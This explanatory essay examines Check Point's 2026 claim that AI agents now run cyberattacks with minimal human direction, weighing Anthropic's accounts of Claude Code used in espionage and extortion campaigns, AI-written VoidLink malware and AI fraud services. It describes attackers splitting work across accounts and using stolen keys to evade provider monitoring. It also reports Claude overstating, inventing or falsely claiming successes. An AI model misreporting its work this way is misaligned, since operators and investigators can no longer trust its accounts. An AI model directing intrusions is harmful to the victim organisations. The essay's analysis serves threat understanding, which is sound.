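# Check Point's 2026 report that AI now carries out cyberattacks with minimal human help

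## What it means for AI to carry out a cyberattack

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, spy on, disrupt or damage a computer system without its owner's permission. Attackers have always used software for this, but until recently a person decided what the software should do next. AI systems that can use a computer themselves have begun to change that. The security company Check Point makes one of the bolder claims about this change. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), published in July, describes AI running live break-ins "with minimal human direction". Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "minimal" means, which depends on what an attack consists of.

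### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer system and everything the attacker does once inside. Security specialists often call its stages a "kill chain". *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) defines the kill chain as a model that runs from first reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. Six stages cover most of an intrusion.

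1. The attacker finds a target by gathering information about organisations and the systems they run.
2. The attacker gets in, perhaps through a flaw in a program or with a stolen password.
3. From that first foothold the attacker gains wider access, collecting more passwords and the permissions that an ordinary account lacks.
4. The attacker moves from machine to machine inside the network, towards the ones that hold something of value.
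5. The attacker copies data out, or alters or destroys it.
6. If the motive is profit, the attacker demands money, for instance in return for restoring the data or keeping it private.

In real attacks, attackers may skip or repeat stages, or stop at the fifth because they came to spy. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that most of the industry uses. It lists 15 goals, compared with six in the list above. Attackers pursue some of the extra goals, such as hiding from defenders or keeping their access, alongside the others. Demanding money is not listed as a separate goal. Studies from before the spring of 2026 list 14 goals because ATT&CK then treated hiding from defences and disabling them as one. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the catalogue split them in April. A study that finds AI at work in "all 14" may therefore be describing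 the same thing as one that lists 15.

The catalogue sorts attacks by the attacker's goal at each stage and was not built to record who or what makes the decisions. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) complain that the version they used has no entry for an AI system that links the stages by itself or changes course during an attack. MITRE's October update added techniques that involve AI but left the 15 goals unchanged (*Updates*, 2026).

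Attackers often get in through a vulnerability. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers weaknesses in an organisation's procedures as well as its systems, but in accounts of AI and hacking the word nearly always means a software flaw that an attacker can abuse. The code that abuses the flaw is an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. Once the flaw becomes public, it is called an "n-day", according to TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* page. Many n-days remain useful to attackers because a fix protects only those who install it. The difference matters for judging AI because few people can find a zero-day and write an exploit for it, while an AI system that tries published exploits on machines whose owners never updated them mostly saves the attacker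 time.

### Chatbots, scripts and agents

A large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is an AI system that is trained on text and can write, reason and produce code. When used as a chatbot, it only gives answers. Someone who asks it for help breaking into a computer system still has to read each answer, judge whether it is any good, act on it and ask the next question.

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools that let it act. It takes a step, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next step. It repeats this until it reaches the goal or gives up, or until someone stops it. A person no longer has to be there to copy things back and forth between the chatbot and the computer.

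Cyberattacks could run without human control long before language models existed. A worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, needs no operator after its release. Defenders automated too. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on AI for cyber defence, describes response software that runs prepared routines by itself but leaves human analysts to judge which alarms are real and what to do about them. These older programs all follow steps that somebody wrote in advance. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents in security, explains that earlier automation runs a predefined workflow and adapts only when a person rewrites it, whereas an agent revises its actions as results come in.

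A script tries a fixed list of actions and moves on if none of them works. An agent can use what it finds along the way to work out another route that nobody told it about. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) draws the same distinction between a scanner, which flags whatever matches a known pattern, and an agent, which can decide which parts of a website look promising and try something tailored to them. According to Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist who helps build such agents, scanners are "automated", only agents can begin to be "autonomous", and security vendors blur the two words in their advertising.

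An AI that carries out a cyberattack may differ in kind from an attack script, or it may only be a more sophisticated one. The best argument I know of for a difference in kind comes from the law of war.

In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) ask when a civilian who launches a cyberattack counts as taking part in the fighting. The law already deals with devices that act after a delay. A person who lays a mine decides then what will set it off, and although chance determines who steps on it, the mine makes no decisions. A computer worm similarly follows rules its author set before releasing it. But an AI agent given only a goal decides what to attack, and how, after the person has launched it, using information that person never saw. The cases differ in when someone or something makes the decisions; unpredictability alone does not distinguish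 them, because mines are unpredictable too.

A long series of commands run without a human typing them is weak evidence of an AI agent, because a script can produce one too. A step that makes sense only as a response to the result of the previous step is stronger evidence.

### What "minimal human help" can mean

An attack has three parts, each of which a person or an AI may do. Setup means choosing the target and providing the computers, accounts, tools and instructions. Direction means deciding what to do next once the attack is under way. Execution means carrying out each step. The operator is the person or group for whom the attack is carried out, although Check Point Research also uses the word for the AI itself, which it says has crossed "from assistant to operator".

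A person using a chatbot sets up and carries out the attack themselves, with the chatbot advising on what to do next. A worm carries out the attack itself, but follows a course its author set beforehand. Only an agent can take over directing the attack while it is under way, and it can take on any share of the direction.

Saito and colleagues describe five levels of how much the person decides. At the first, the person names the target, the method and every step. At the second, the person names the target and the general kind of method, and at the third, only the target. At the fourth, the person gives the system a range within which to pick its own targets, and at the fifth, only an objective. The same system can run at any of the five levels, so readers can infer little from a product's name about how much its user decided. The upper levels are harder to tell apart. In the example that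 Saito and colleagues give for the fifth level, the attacker has already named the organisation to hit and leaves the system to find the weak machines inside it. "Choosing the target" may mean picking a company or picking a computer, so people who disagree about whether an AI chose its target may be using "target" in different senses.

Approval during the attack is a separate question, which Saito and colleagues leave off their scale. An operator may give an agent a very loose goal and still insist on approving each step. It is unclear how much control this gives the operator, because the agent frames the options, and approval gives less control as the agent gets better at framing them.

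Writers also disagree on how much human involvement an "autonomous" system can have. Mayoral-Vilches applies a strict rule, under which a system can't reach the top level of a zero-to-five scale if a person can veto it at any point. One security-testing product, advertised as needing no human input, fails that test because its maker's staff reviewed the findings before sending them out. Read literally, the rule would also exclude almost every attack, since an operator can usually stop the system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, treats autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without its user's involvement. It separates this from capability, which is how well the agent performs, so an agent can be highly autonomous and still achieve nothing.

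### One attack, three descriptions

An invented case shows how much the descriptions can differ. A thief has heard that a chain of garden centres is careless with its records, and wants its customer list. On Friday evening the thief rents a computer, pays for access to an AI model, connects the model to some tools and writes half a page of instructions.

The agent works until Sunday night and takes 1,500 steps. Most follow obviously from the step before, but 60 require a real choice. The agent makes 57 of these choices alone. For the other three, it messages the thief to ask whether to go into the payroll records as well, whether to copy the list now or wait, and how much money to demand. The thief answers each question within a minute.

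| Part of the attack | The thief | The agent | A headline it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | All of it | None | "Human-led attack" |
| Direction | 3 choices of 60 | 57 choices of 60 | "AI attack with minimal human help" |
| Execution | None | All 1,500 steps | "Fully autonomous attack" |

None of those headlines would be a lie. Even the middle row is open to argument, because a count gives every choice equal weight. The agent made 95% of the choices, but the thief made the three with the most serious consequences.

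Small changes to this example would change how the attack is described. If the thief had slept through the weekend and the agent had made all 60 choices, the AI alone would have directed the attack, but a person's decision on Friday would still have led to the harm to the garden centres. If the thief had clicked "approve" 1,500 times without reading, the record would show 1,500 human interventions but hardly any human direction. If the customer list had been ten years old, the attack would have been just as autonomous but much less harmful. A percentage of an attack "done by AI" therefore means little unless its author explains what it is a percentage of.

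### What each kind of evidence can miss

Investigators seldom get to see all three parts. They most often have indicators of compromise, which NIST's *Indicator of Compromise* entry describes as technical traces suggesting that an attack is coming, under way or already over, such as the internet address an attack came from or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. These indicators are especially useful because a company that receives them can search its own records to learn whether the same attacker has been there. Some stay useful longer than others. Paine and colleagues explain that a trivial change to a file gives it a new fingerprint, while an attacker's habits and methods are much harder to change but also harder for a defender to identify.

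An address or a fingerprint can confirm that an intrusion took place, but it is little help in determining whether a person or an AI agent chose the next move. Malware that a model helped to write may contain no AI and behave like any other malware. In most of the cases that Check Point Research describes, AI's role was discovered through the attacker's mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, not through anything the victim noticed.

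Six kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and each has its own blind spot:

- AI companies' misuse records can show what an attacker asked of a model and what the model did, but a company sees only its own models and reports only the accounts it catches, so an attacker who runs a downloaded model on private machines stays out of view.
- Attackers' own servers and logs, when researchers recover them, can show the person's instructions beside the agent's steps, but they come from attackers careless enough to expose them.
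- Traces on the attacked systems show what happened there and when, but the instructions behind it usually sit somewhere else.
- Controlled tests can take the person out altogether and measure how far an AI gets, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that results in controlled settings give only limited insight into real attacks.
- Accidents in which an AI under test entered real systems involve real defences, but the testers supplied the setup and no criminal chose the victim.
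- Statistics might show how common AI-run attacks are, but they miss whatever nobody recognised as AI, and a rise in the numbers may reflect better detection.

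## What Check Point's report claims and what it rests on

Check Point Software Technologies, based in Tel Aviv, says it has more than 100,000 customer organisations. Its research arm, Check Point Research, dates the *AI Security Report 2026* to 14 July 2026, while the company's press release, issued from Singapore, is dated 13 July. The report is the second edition of an annual series, and its claim about AI running break-ins rests on one chapter. The other chapters cover attacks on AI systems themselves, faked voices, faces and documents, and employees exposing confidential data by typing it into AI tools. Check Point Research found that the share of prompts with a high risk of exposing sensitive data rose from 2% to 4% in a year.

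### How strongly Check Point words the claim

In the report's signed introduction, Lotem Finkelstein, the vice president in charge of Check Point Research, writes that "AI has crossed into the live attack chain," a sentence that much of the coverage picked up. Finkelstein then writes that "we documented" intrusions in which AI worked autonomously, "generating thousands of commands across dozens of sessions with minimal human direction".

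Check Point's press release, *AI Has Crossed from Assistant to Operator* (2026), uses a narrower phrase, "minimal human direction between steps". "Between steps" means that once a person has given an instruction, the AI goes from one step to the next without waiting to be told. The wording leaves open how many instructions the person gave and who chose the target. Without "between steps", a reader could easily suppose that a person hardly took part.

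Other versions of the claim go further. In the same press release, Finkelstein describes AI as "running operations as a sole operation, that once required a skilled team", which could mean that the AI works alone or that one criminal does. Check Point Research writes of AI on its own web page, "Where it once helped attackers prepare, it now runs the operation." "The human set the architecture in motion," Check Point writes on the company blog about a breach of Mexican government agencies. "The AI ran the operation." By this account, a person did the setup and the AI both directed and carried out the attack. The wording also differs slightly between the report, where AI plays a role in "nearly every stage" of an attack, and the press release, where it plays a role in "every stage".

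Finkelstein contrasts this with the year before, when the company "described AI as a force multiplier" that made existing techniques faster, cheaper and easier to use. The first edition took roughly that view. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025) describes attackers as using AI to "enhance their capabilities", and malware (malicious software) developed with AI as still "in the early stages". But the company's summary of that edition, Check Point's *AI Security Report 2025*, already described AI as in use "across the entire cyber attack lifecycle". The new claim in 2026 was therefore that AI runs the attack, rather than that it is used at every stage.

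Check Point was also still using the older description more recently than Finkelstein's "a year ago" suggests. Check Point Research's *Cyber Security Report 2026* (2026), published on 28 January, put its AI findings under the heading "AI as a Force Multiplier Across Cyber Attacks". Two months later, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reported only "early signs" of AI as a working part of live attacks. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), published by 26 May, reported that AI had "advanced from development and planning to real-time operational deployment".

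Check Point's wording changed most between the end of March and the end of May. The two criminal operations at the centre of the May digest had started well before then. The intruder in the Mexican case finished in mid-February, and Bissa Scanner had been running since September 2025. Outside investigators published their findings on both in April. A company can reasonably change its mind when new evidence comes out, but the speed at which Check Point's wording changed is weak evidence of how quickly attackers changed their methods.

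Press coverage also varied in how strongly it stated the claim. The boldest headline was Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in*. In August two sister publications ran nearly identical articles, Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers* and THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers*, which more cautiously described AI as "beginning to operate inside real-world attacks". I think the softer wording is closer to the evidence, which consists of a handful of cases. None of the three articles names the organisations that investigated the live intrusions, so readers would probably assume that Check Point had.

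### Where the live cases come from

The part of the report about live attacks rests on five cases and links to five other investigators: Anthropic, whose models several of the attackers used; the security companies Gambit Security and Sysdig; The DFIR Report, which publishes detailed investigations of intrusions; and an independent researcher who blogs.

| Case | Source | What Check Point Research says AI did |
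|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Anthropic | 80–90% of the tactical work |
| Breach of nine Mexican government agencies | Gambit Security | Broke in, explored networks and analysed stolen data |
| Bissa Scanner, a mass-exploitation campaign | The DFIR Report | Helped the operator refine the software and pick out valuable access |
| Theft of a database | Sysdig | Worked inside the network and copied out the data in under an hour |
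| Attacks on FortiGate network security devices worldwide | Independent researcher | Took part at several stages |

The sentence that begins "we documented" seems to describe the second row, because only the Mexican breach has figures of that kind (5,317 commands in 34 sessions). Check Point credits those figures to "industry reports" in the press release. Finkelstein also writes of watching "criminal groups" breach government agencies with AI as the main operator, but the case study describes a single attacker.

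"Documented" can mean collecting what others have found. Check Point appears to use such words loosely. The page for its regular digests, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest Resource Hub*, lists "major research of the last months" among its "primary sources". The chapter on attacks is plainer, referring at the start to "public reporting and real incidents". But Finkelstein promises a report grounded in "Check Point Research incidents, telemetry, and original case studies", and the coverage of live attacks doesn't fit that description.

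Check Point's and Gambit Security's accounts of the Mexican breach rest on the same investigation, so one doesn't corroborate the other. Still, the report draws on five investigators who looked at different attacks, which is stronger evidence than one company's word, and it is useful to have their findings in one place.

Some of the five cases support the claim better than others. Check Point Research places AI "one step back from exploitation" in the Bissa Scanner operation, and it does not say how the person and the AI divided the work in the FortiGate attacks. It notes that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise for the espionage campaign, which made the account hard for outsiders to verify. The Mexican breach and Sysdig's case are therefore the best evidence of AI directing a live intrusion, though in the Mexican breach the attacker typed 1,088 instructions, about one for every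 five commands.

### VoidLink: a tool that AI built

Check Point Research's own investigations in this chapter are about AI building attack tools. The most impressive of these tools is VoidLink, malware for Linux computers. An attacker who has already broken into a machine can use VoidLink to keep hidden control of it, and can add any of more than 30 modules for further work inside.

According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the researchers first took the VoidLink malware for a large project by an advanced group. They then found that its developer had left a server directory open, with source code, plans and progress records inside. The plans described three development teams and a 30-week timetable, which made the malware look like the work of a well-funded organisation.

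But the researchers watched VoidLink grow much faster than the timetable allowed. The earliest plan is dated 27 November 2025, and a test record from 4 December shows working software of more than 88,000 lines. The three teams existed only in the plan, which an AI model had written. The researchers concluded that a single person had probably used that plan as a blueprint.

The developer set the goals and supplied an outline design and a small amount of existing code. The AI turned these into a detailed design, coding standards and a schedule. An AI agent in TRAE, a commercial programming tool from the Chinese company ByteDance, then wrote the software in stages, so that each stage produced working software the developer could test. The developer directed, reviewed and refined the work.

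Two checks support this account. First, the recovered code follows the recovered standards so closely that the researchers saw little room for doubt about where the code came from. Second, they gave a model the same plans in the same programming tool, and it began to produce code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. By itself, the second check shows only that a model could have written VoidLink from those plans, not how much the real developer corrected by hand. The dates are better evidence on that point, since it is hard to see how one person could have typed 88,000 lines in a week. Elastic, another security company, obtained and analysed some of the source code and also found the evidence of AI authorship "compelling" (*Illuminating VoidLink*).

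In January the researchers wrote that a single individual "likely" drove the VoidLink project, and they mentioned the existing code that the AI started from and later rewrote. The July report leaves out both qualifications and describes VoidLink as the work of one person in under a week.

None of this is evidence of AI running an attack, and in January Check Point Research called VoidLink "not a fully AI-orchestrated attack". AI was used in setup, to write the malware. A criminal could install VoidLink and then direct every step of an intrusion personally. The same is true of the other AI-written malware that Check Point Research investigated itself, including a Windows backdoor from KONNI, a North Korean group.

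VoidLink is also weak evidence for another of Finkelstein's claims, that the "expertise barrier" between capable attackers and the rest is disappearing. In its March digest, Check Point Research stressed that the developer combined AI with "deep security knowledge", and that most criminals on the forums it monitors still used AI crudely. VoidLink therefore shows AI helping an expert do the work of a team. A better example of AI raising a beginner's level is FunkSec, a ransomware group that Check Point Research studied in late 2024. A relatively inexperienced developer there probably used AI to produce software beyond their own ability.

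### The Gentlemen: a ransomware group that talks about AI

Ransomware makes a victim's files unusable until the victim pays. The Gentlemen offer it as a service: the core group provides the software, and partners called "affiliates" carry out the break-ins and keep 90% of the ransom. The group listed about 332 victims in the first five months of 2026, according to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026). Only one other ransomware service that publishes its victims' names listed more. *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), by the security company KELA, also ranks the group second in the world. The July report calls the group "mid-tier", which is odd given these rankings.

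In early May, someone offered the group's internal data for sale for $10,000. The seller's screenshot showed more than 16 gigabytes of data. Check Point Research obtained a sample of about 44 megabytes, well under 1% of the total. The sample includes conversations among nine accounts, which give an unusually direct view of how criminals use AI in their work.

The group's members mostly use AI to write code. The administrator said he built the group's management panel in three days with AI's help. He also told affiliates to put technical questions to an AI instead of asking them in the group chat. Members compared models and recommended Chinese ones. They discussed having a model on their own computers sort through stolen data, but nobody seems to have done it. One member wrote, "I have no idea how to do that, but I think it's possible."

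People did the rest. The administrator chose targets and assigned them to teams of two or three, which broke in, spread through networks and copied data. In at least one attack, the administrator locked the victim's systems himself. In one negotiation, the group asked for $250,000 and settled for $190,000. Check Point Research describes the method as "human-operated", with AI helping with setup and answering occasional questions.

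These chats weaken the broad version of the claim. If AI "now runs the operation", one of the busiest ransomware groups of 2026 should show some sign of it, and its chats don't. But the sample is tiny, and an affiliate who used an AI agent might not have mentioned it to the others.

The July report attributes to the administrator the line "you still need to understand what you are doing", which Campus Technology repeated as a warning from one member to the others. In the May study, however, those words appear without quotation marks, in the researchers' summary of what he wrote. The wording is therefore probably Check Point's, though the administrator may well have meant exactly that.

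### Fraud services with AI inside

Check Point Research also describes criminal products with AI built in, so buyers need no AI skills. The two main examples are EvilTokens, which is used for scam emails, and ATHR, which is used for phone calls. Most of the original research here, too, was done by other companies, mainly the security firms Sekoia and Abnormal.

EvilTokens first uses fake pages to trick people into giving access to their Microsoft accounts. According to Check Point Research's May digest, one model then reads up to 5,000 of the victim's emails and picks out bank details, payment deadlines and who reports to whom. Another drafts fraudulent emails in the victim's style to persuade a colleague or customer to send money to the wrong account, and a third translates stolen messages for criminals who don't know the language.

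*EvilTokens* (Devendorf, 2026) found the service on sale through the messaging app Telegram. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, says it costs $1,500 plus $500 a month. By April, Sekoia had counted more than 1,000 phishing pages (fake web pages used to steal access) connected with it.

ATHR costs $4,000 and 10% of the profits. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) reports that a buyer gets scam emails, pages that collect passwords, and an AI voice that follows a ten-section script to talk to victims on the phone. One criminal can impersonate several companies at once without hiring callers.

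These services replace people who write scam emails and make scam calls, but they provide little evidence about whether AI can direct an intrusion. In EvilTokens, as Check Point Research describes it, each model does a fixed job at a fixed point in the process. The AI voice in ATHR needs more flexibility because it has to respond to whatever the victim says, but it still follows a script that determines where the conversation goes. In both, the developers made most of the important choices before any victim was involved.

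AI phone fraud also predates 2026. In the 2025 edition, Check Point Research described AI calling systems on sale for about $20,000, whose sellers promised that the AI could depart from its script. ATHR's starting price is a fifth of that plus a share of the profits, though the two products may not be comparable.

### Qualifications in the report itself

The body of the report is more moderate than its introduction. Check Point Research writes that the attack techniques are "mostly familiar" and that AI has mainly made them faster and cheaper. It reports malware that queries an AI model while running on a victim's computer, but describes the two early examples as closer to proofs of concept than to anything in wide use. In discussing AI-built tools, it says that AI makes a skilled attacker faster without replacing "the judgment a human still needs".

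The report is also sceptical about how useful it is for criminals to run models on their own machines. They do it because no AI company can watch them or close their accounts, but the results have disappointed them. In the forum discussions that Check Point Research collected for its March digest, estimates of the cost ran from $5,000 to $50,000, with three to twelve months of training, and users complained that the models made things up. A seller of attack tools said that running one was "more of a burden than something productive". Most criminals have stayed with commercial models, so AI companies have a chance of seeing what they do.

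Most of these cases surfaced through attackers' mistakes or AI companies' monitoring, so they can't show how common AI-run attacks are. In May, Check Point Research acknowledged that operations which avoid such mistakes, or which run on stolen accounts or private models, "remain unclassified", and there could be many of them. The attackers who were caught may also not be typical, since careful criminals probably use AI differently from careless ones.

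### Check Point's commercial interest

Check Point sells protection against the dangers it describes. The press release ties each of its three main recommendations to the company's products, and the blog post about the report names eight products and programmes. Finkelstein warns that the attacker who sets the pace may no longer be human, and says companies should defend themselves "at machine speed". A few paragraphs later, Check Point advertises a product that works at machine speed, which companies would have less reason to buy if AI only helped human attackers work a little faster.

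This gives the company a motive to describe its cases as strongly as it can, and the blog and the introduction tend to do so. But the press release includes the careful words "between steps", and Check Point Research also published several findings that don't help it sell anything, such as criminals' disappointment with private models and the ordinary, human way in which The Gentlemen work.

More importantly, the report links to the original investigations behind its cases, and Check Point's blog post names Gambit Security, Sekoia and Abnormal at the end. Some of these firms also sell security products, so their accounts need the same scrutiny as Check Point's. But they hold the evidence about what the AI did and what the person did, and the claim of "minimal human direction" depends on that evidence much more than on Check Point's own findings.

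## AI companies' records of misuse: the espionage campaign of 2025

Check Point Research took its 80–90% figure from Anthropic, whose Claude models the attackers had used. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team that looks for criminals and spies among the company's users, and almost everything publicly known about the espionage campaign comes from that team and its colleagues. They could see some parts of the attack unusually well but could hardly see others.

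### What an AI company can see

When Claude works as an agent, its actions and their results all pass through Anthropic's service, so the company can see an attacker's instructions, what the model did in response, and when.

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity and spent the next ten days tracing it and banning accounts, according to Logan Graham, who leads the company's team that tests models for dangerous abilities. He spoke at a December 2025 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Automated systems flag suspicious activity for human investigators, who had to piece this campaign together because the attackers had spread their work over many accounts.

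Anthropic can't see what people do outside Claude, such as using other models, planning, writing software or talking to each other. It also may not know who is using Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign using stolen access keys, so the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners.

The effect on the victim can be just as hard to judge. To learn whether a break-in worked, Anthropic relies largely on the results returned to the model and the model's own summaries, and Claude's summaries in the espionage campaign were sometimes false. Anthropic also can't see what happens after an attacker passes stolen access to colleagues who don't use Claude, which it believes happened in this campaign.

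### The extortion case of summer 2025

Anthropic's August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had already described one attack in which Claude did much of the work. A criminal the company calls GTG-2002 (for "generative threat group", its label for attackers who misuse AI) used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including hospitals and other healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of locking them. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher.

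The criminal gave Claude a standing list of preferred methods and priorities. Claude searched thousands of internet-facing systems for ways in, worked on the break-ins as they happened, sorted the stolen data and wrote the ransom notes. According to Anthropic, Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions" about how to get into a network, which data to take and how to word the threats. It also used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand.

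Anthropic hasn't been consistent about how much of this the person directed. The August report credits Claude with strategic decisions, but it also describes Claude's part in the break-ins as "real-time assistance" and "guidance", which sounds more like an adviser's role. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, Anthropic contrasted the case with a newer one and wrote that in the earlier case humans had been "very much still in the loop, directing the operations".

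These claims are partly compatible, because a model can carry out every step of an attack that a person directs. But a model that decides what to steal and how much to demand for it is partly directing the attack. The sample documents in the August report don't resolve this conflict, because Anthropic labels them as simulations.

### The espionage campaign, GTG-1002

In the newer case, Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 that a group, GTG-1002, was using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, banks and other financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's full account from November, reports "a handful" of confirmed break-ins. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic has never named the victims, but Guru and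 colleagues added in June 2026 that the victims included government and critical infrastructure targets in more than one country.

People did most of the setup. They chose the organisations and built a framework, software that divided an attack into small tasks, passed them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Most of Claude's tools were free programs that legitimate security testers also use. Klein said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was "the hardest part of this entire system". Once it was built, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

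Claude then surveyed each target's systems and looked for weaknesses, working on several organisations at once. It reported to a person, who decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened, but a person had to authorise using them to move further into the network, particularly into sensitive systems. Claude searched databases and sorted what it found by its value to an intelligence service. A person made the final decision about what to copy out and keep. Claude also kept records throughout, so that the operators could stop and resume an attack or hand it to somebody else.

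In its blog post about the campaign, Anthropic estimates that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" for each target.

| Part of the attack | Extortion, summer 2025 | Espionage, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | One criminal supplied the methods and priorities | A group built the framework and chose about 30 organisations |
| Direction | Shared; Claude helped decide what to steal and how much to demand | Claude chose steps within each stage; people decided whether to go on to the next |
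| Execution | Mostly Claude | Mostly Claude |

Anthropic presents the second case as an escalation, and it was one in that people intervened much less often while the operation attacked more targets at once. The spies automated more of the routine work but kept the decisions with the most serious consequences for themselves. If the August account is right, the extortionist left some of those decisions to Claude, including what to take. The spies' approach seems sensible for an intelligence service, which has more to lose from a clumsy break-in than a lone criminal does.

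Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Graham cited the network that the attackers used to hide their location, their choice of targets, and working hours that matched a Chinese office schedule, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could run a private one, and suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be seen. Graham's explanation was that Claude was good at the work. Anthropic has since reported that a Russian espionage group also used Claude, so state hackers apparently accept the risk of being watched. The attackers' identity and their reasons for using Claude have little bearing on how autonomous the attack was.

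### Where the 80–90% comes from

Anthropic says it reached the 80–90% figure through "analysis of operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". It hasn't published the calculation, and its descriptions of what the percentage measures vary. In the full account, Claude did 80–90% of "tactical work" and people supplied 10–20% of "total effort". In the blog post, AI performed 80–90% of "the campaign". Graham told Congress in his spoken testimony that the attackers had automated 80–90% of the work that previously needed humans. In his written testimony, he said Claude had automated 80–90% of the tasks.

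Building the framework was part of the campaign, and Klein thought it was the hardest part, but it wasn't tactical work. So if building it took a team several weeks, Claude could have done 90% of the tactical work but much less than 90% of the whole campaign.

The 10–20% figure doesn't seem to be a share of time either. Anthropic gives two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, breaking in and looking around, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. If we pair the shorter times with each other and do the same with the longer ones, the person accounts for only 3–5% of the total time.

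The clearest guide is Graham's written testimony, which describes the remaining 10–20% as tasks in which the operators "reviewed Claude's outputs and directed the models". On that reading, the percentage mainly measures execution and the human share consists of direction, so the figure does not mean that Claude made 80–90% of the decisions.

The speed of the attack is good evidence that Claude executed it. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than anyone could type. The blog post originally said "thousands of requests per second", but Anthropic corrected it the next day. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, which suggests that it was working through stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

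Anthropic goes further and writes that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model". The tempo does rule out a person using Claude as a chatbot, but a script can be just as fast, and the framework was partly scripted. According to Anthropic, the framework kept track of the attack and managed the move from one phase to the next. Some of the direction therefore came from code that people had written in advance, rather than from Claude or a person at the keyboard, and the percentage doesn't separate the code's part from Claude's.

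There are better signs that Claude directed at least part of the attack. Anthropic says Claude worked out, without detailed instructions, which stolen passwords opened which systems and which of a company's databases were worth copying. Both tasks depend on what the previous steps turned up. A log of even one such sequence would let outsiders judge how much Claude was choosing for itself, but Anthropic hasn't released one.

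It is also unclear why people approved each stage. Klein said that Claude didn't test a target's defences until a person had reviewed its findings, and Graham said that the attack "fundamentally required" a human at several points. The attackers may have needed those checks, or they may have kept them out of caution when they could have done without them. The record of approvals fits both explanations, but only the first would show a limit on what Claude could do.

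### Claude's mistakes

The checks were needed partly because Claude kept making mistakes. Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Graham added that it sometimes reported success when it had failed. The operators had to verify all its results, which used up some of the time it had saved. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

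Anthropic gives no error rate, so it is hard to say how large an obstacle these errors were. Klein and Graham both estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of about ten people, though Graham called the figure preliminary. Neither said whether it accounts for the time spent checking.

The mistakes also affect the evidence, because investigators who read the transcripts see the same false claims that the operators saw. Anthropic says that it "validated" the successful break-ins and notified affected organisations, some of which may have confirmed what happened, but it doesn't explain how it validated them. Its count of "a handful" is at least as cautious as one would expect if its team had discounted Claude's false claims.

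### What the critics said, and what Anthropic has answered

Security researchers immediately complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," wrote Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher. A consultant who goes by "Kostas T" called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to its article *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

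Klein replied that Anthropic was sharing indicators "within private circles" but hadn't wanted to give them to the general public. Graham later said that the recipients included other leading AI companies. This helps those companies, and perhaps their customers, but leaves everyone else unable to check Anthropic's account. Anthropic has since become more open, and its September 2026 report includes indicators for several attackers, including the Russian espionage group and criminals linked to the extortion gang ShinyHunters. That report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so it has no indicators for GTG-1002, and Beaumont's objection still applies to that campaign.

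Even so, indicators could only have helped confirm the break-ins. The evidence of how much of the work Claude did is in Anthropic's records.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defence agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had to intervene, where the model had made things up and how reliable its results were. Anthropic had already given a rough answer on interventions when it reported four to six decision points. It has described the kinds of mistakes Claude made without saying how many there were. It has published nothing that would let an outsider judge how AI compared with standard tools.

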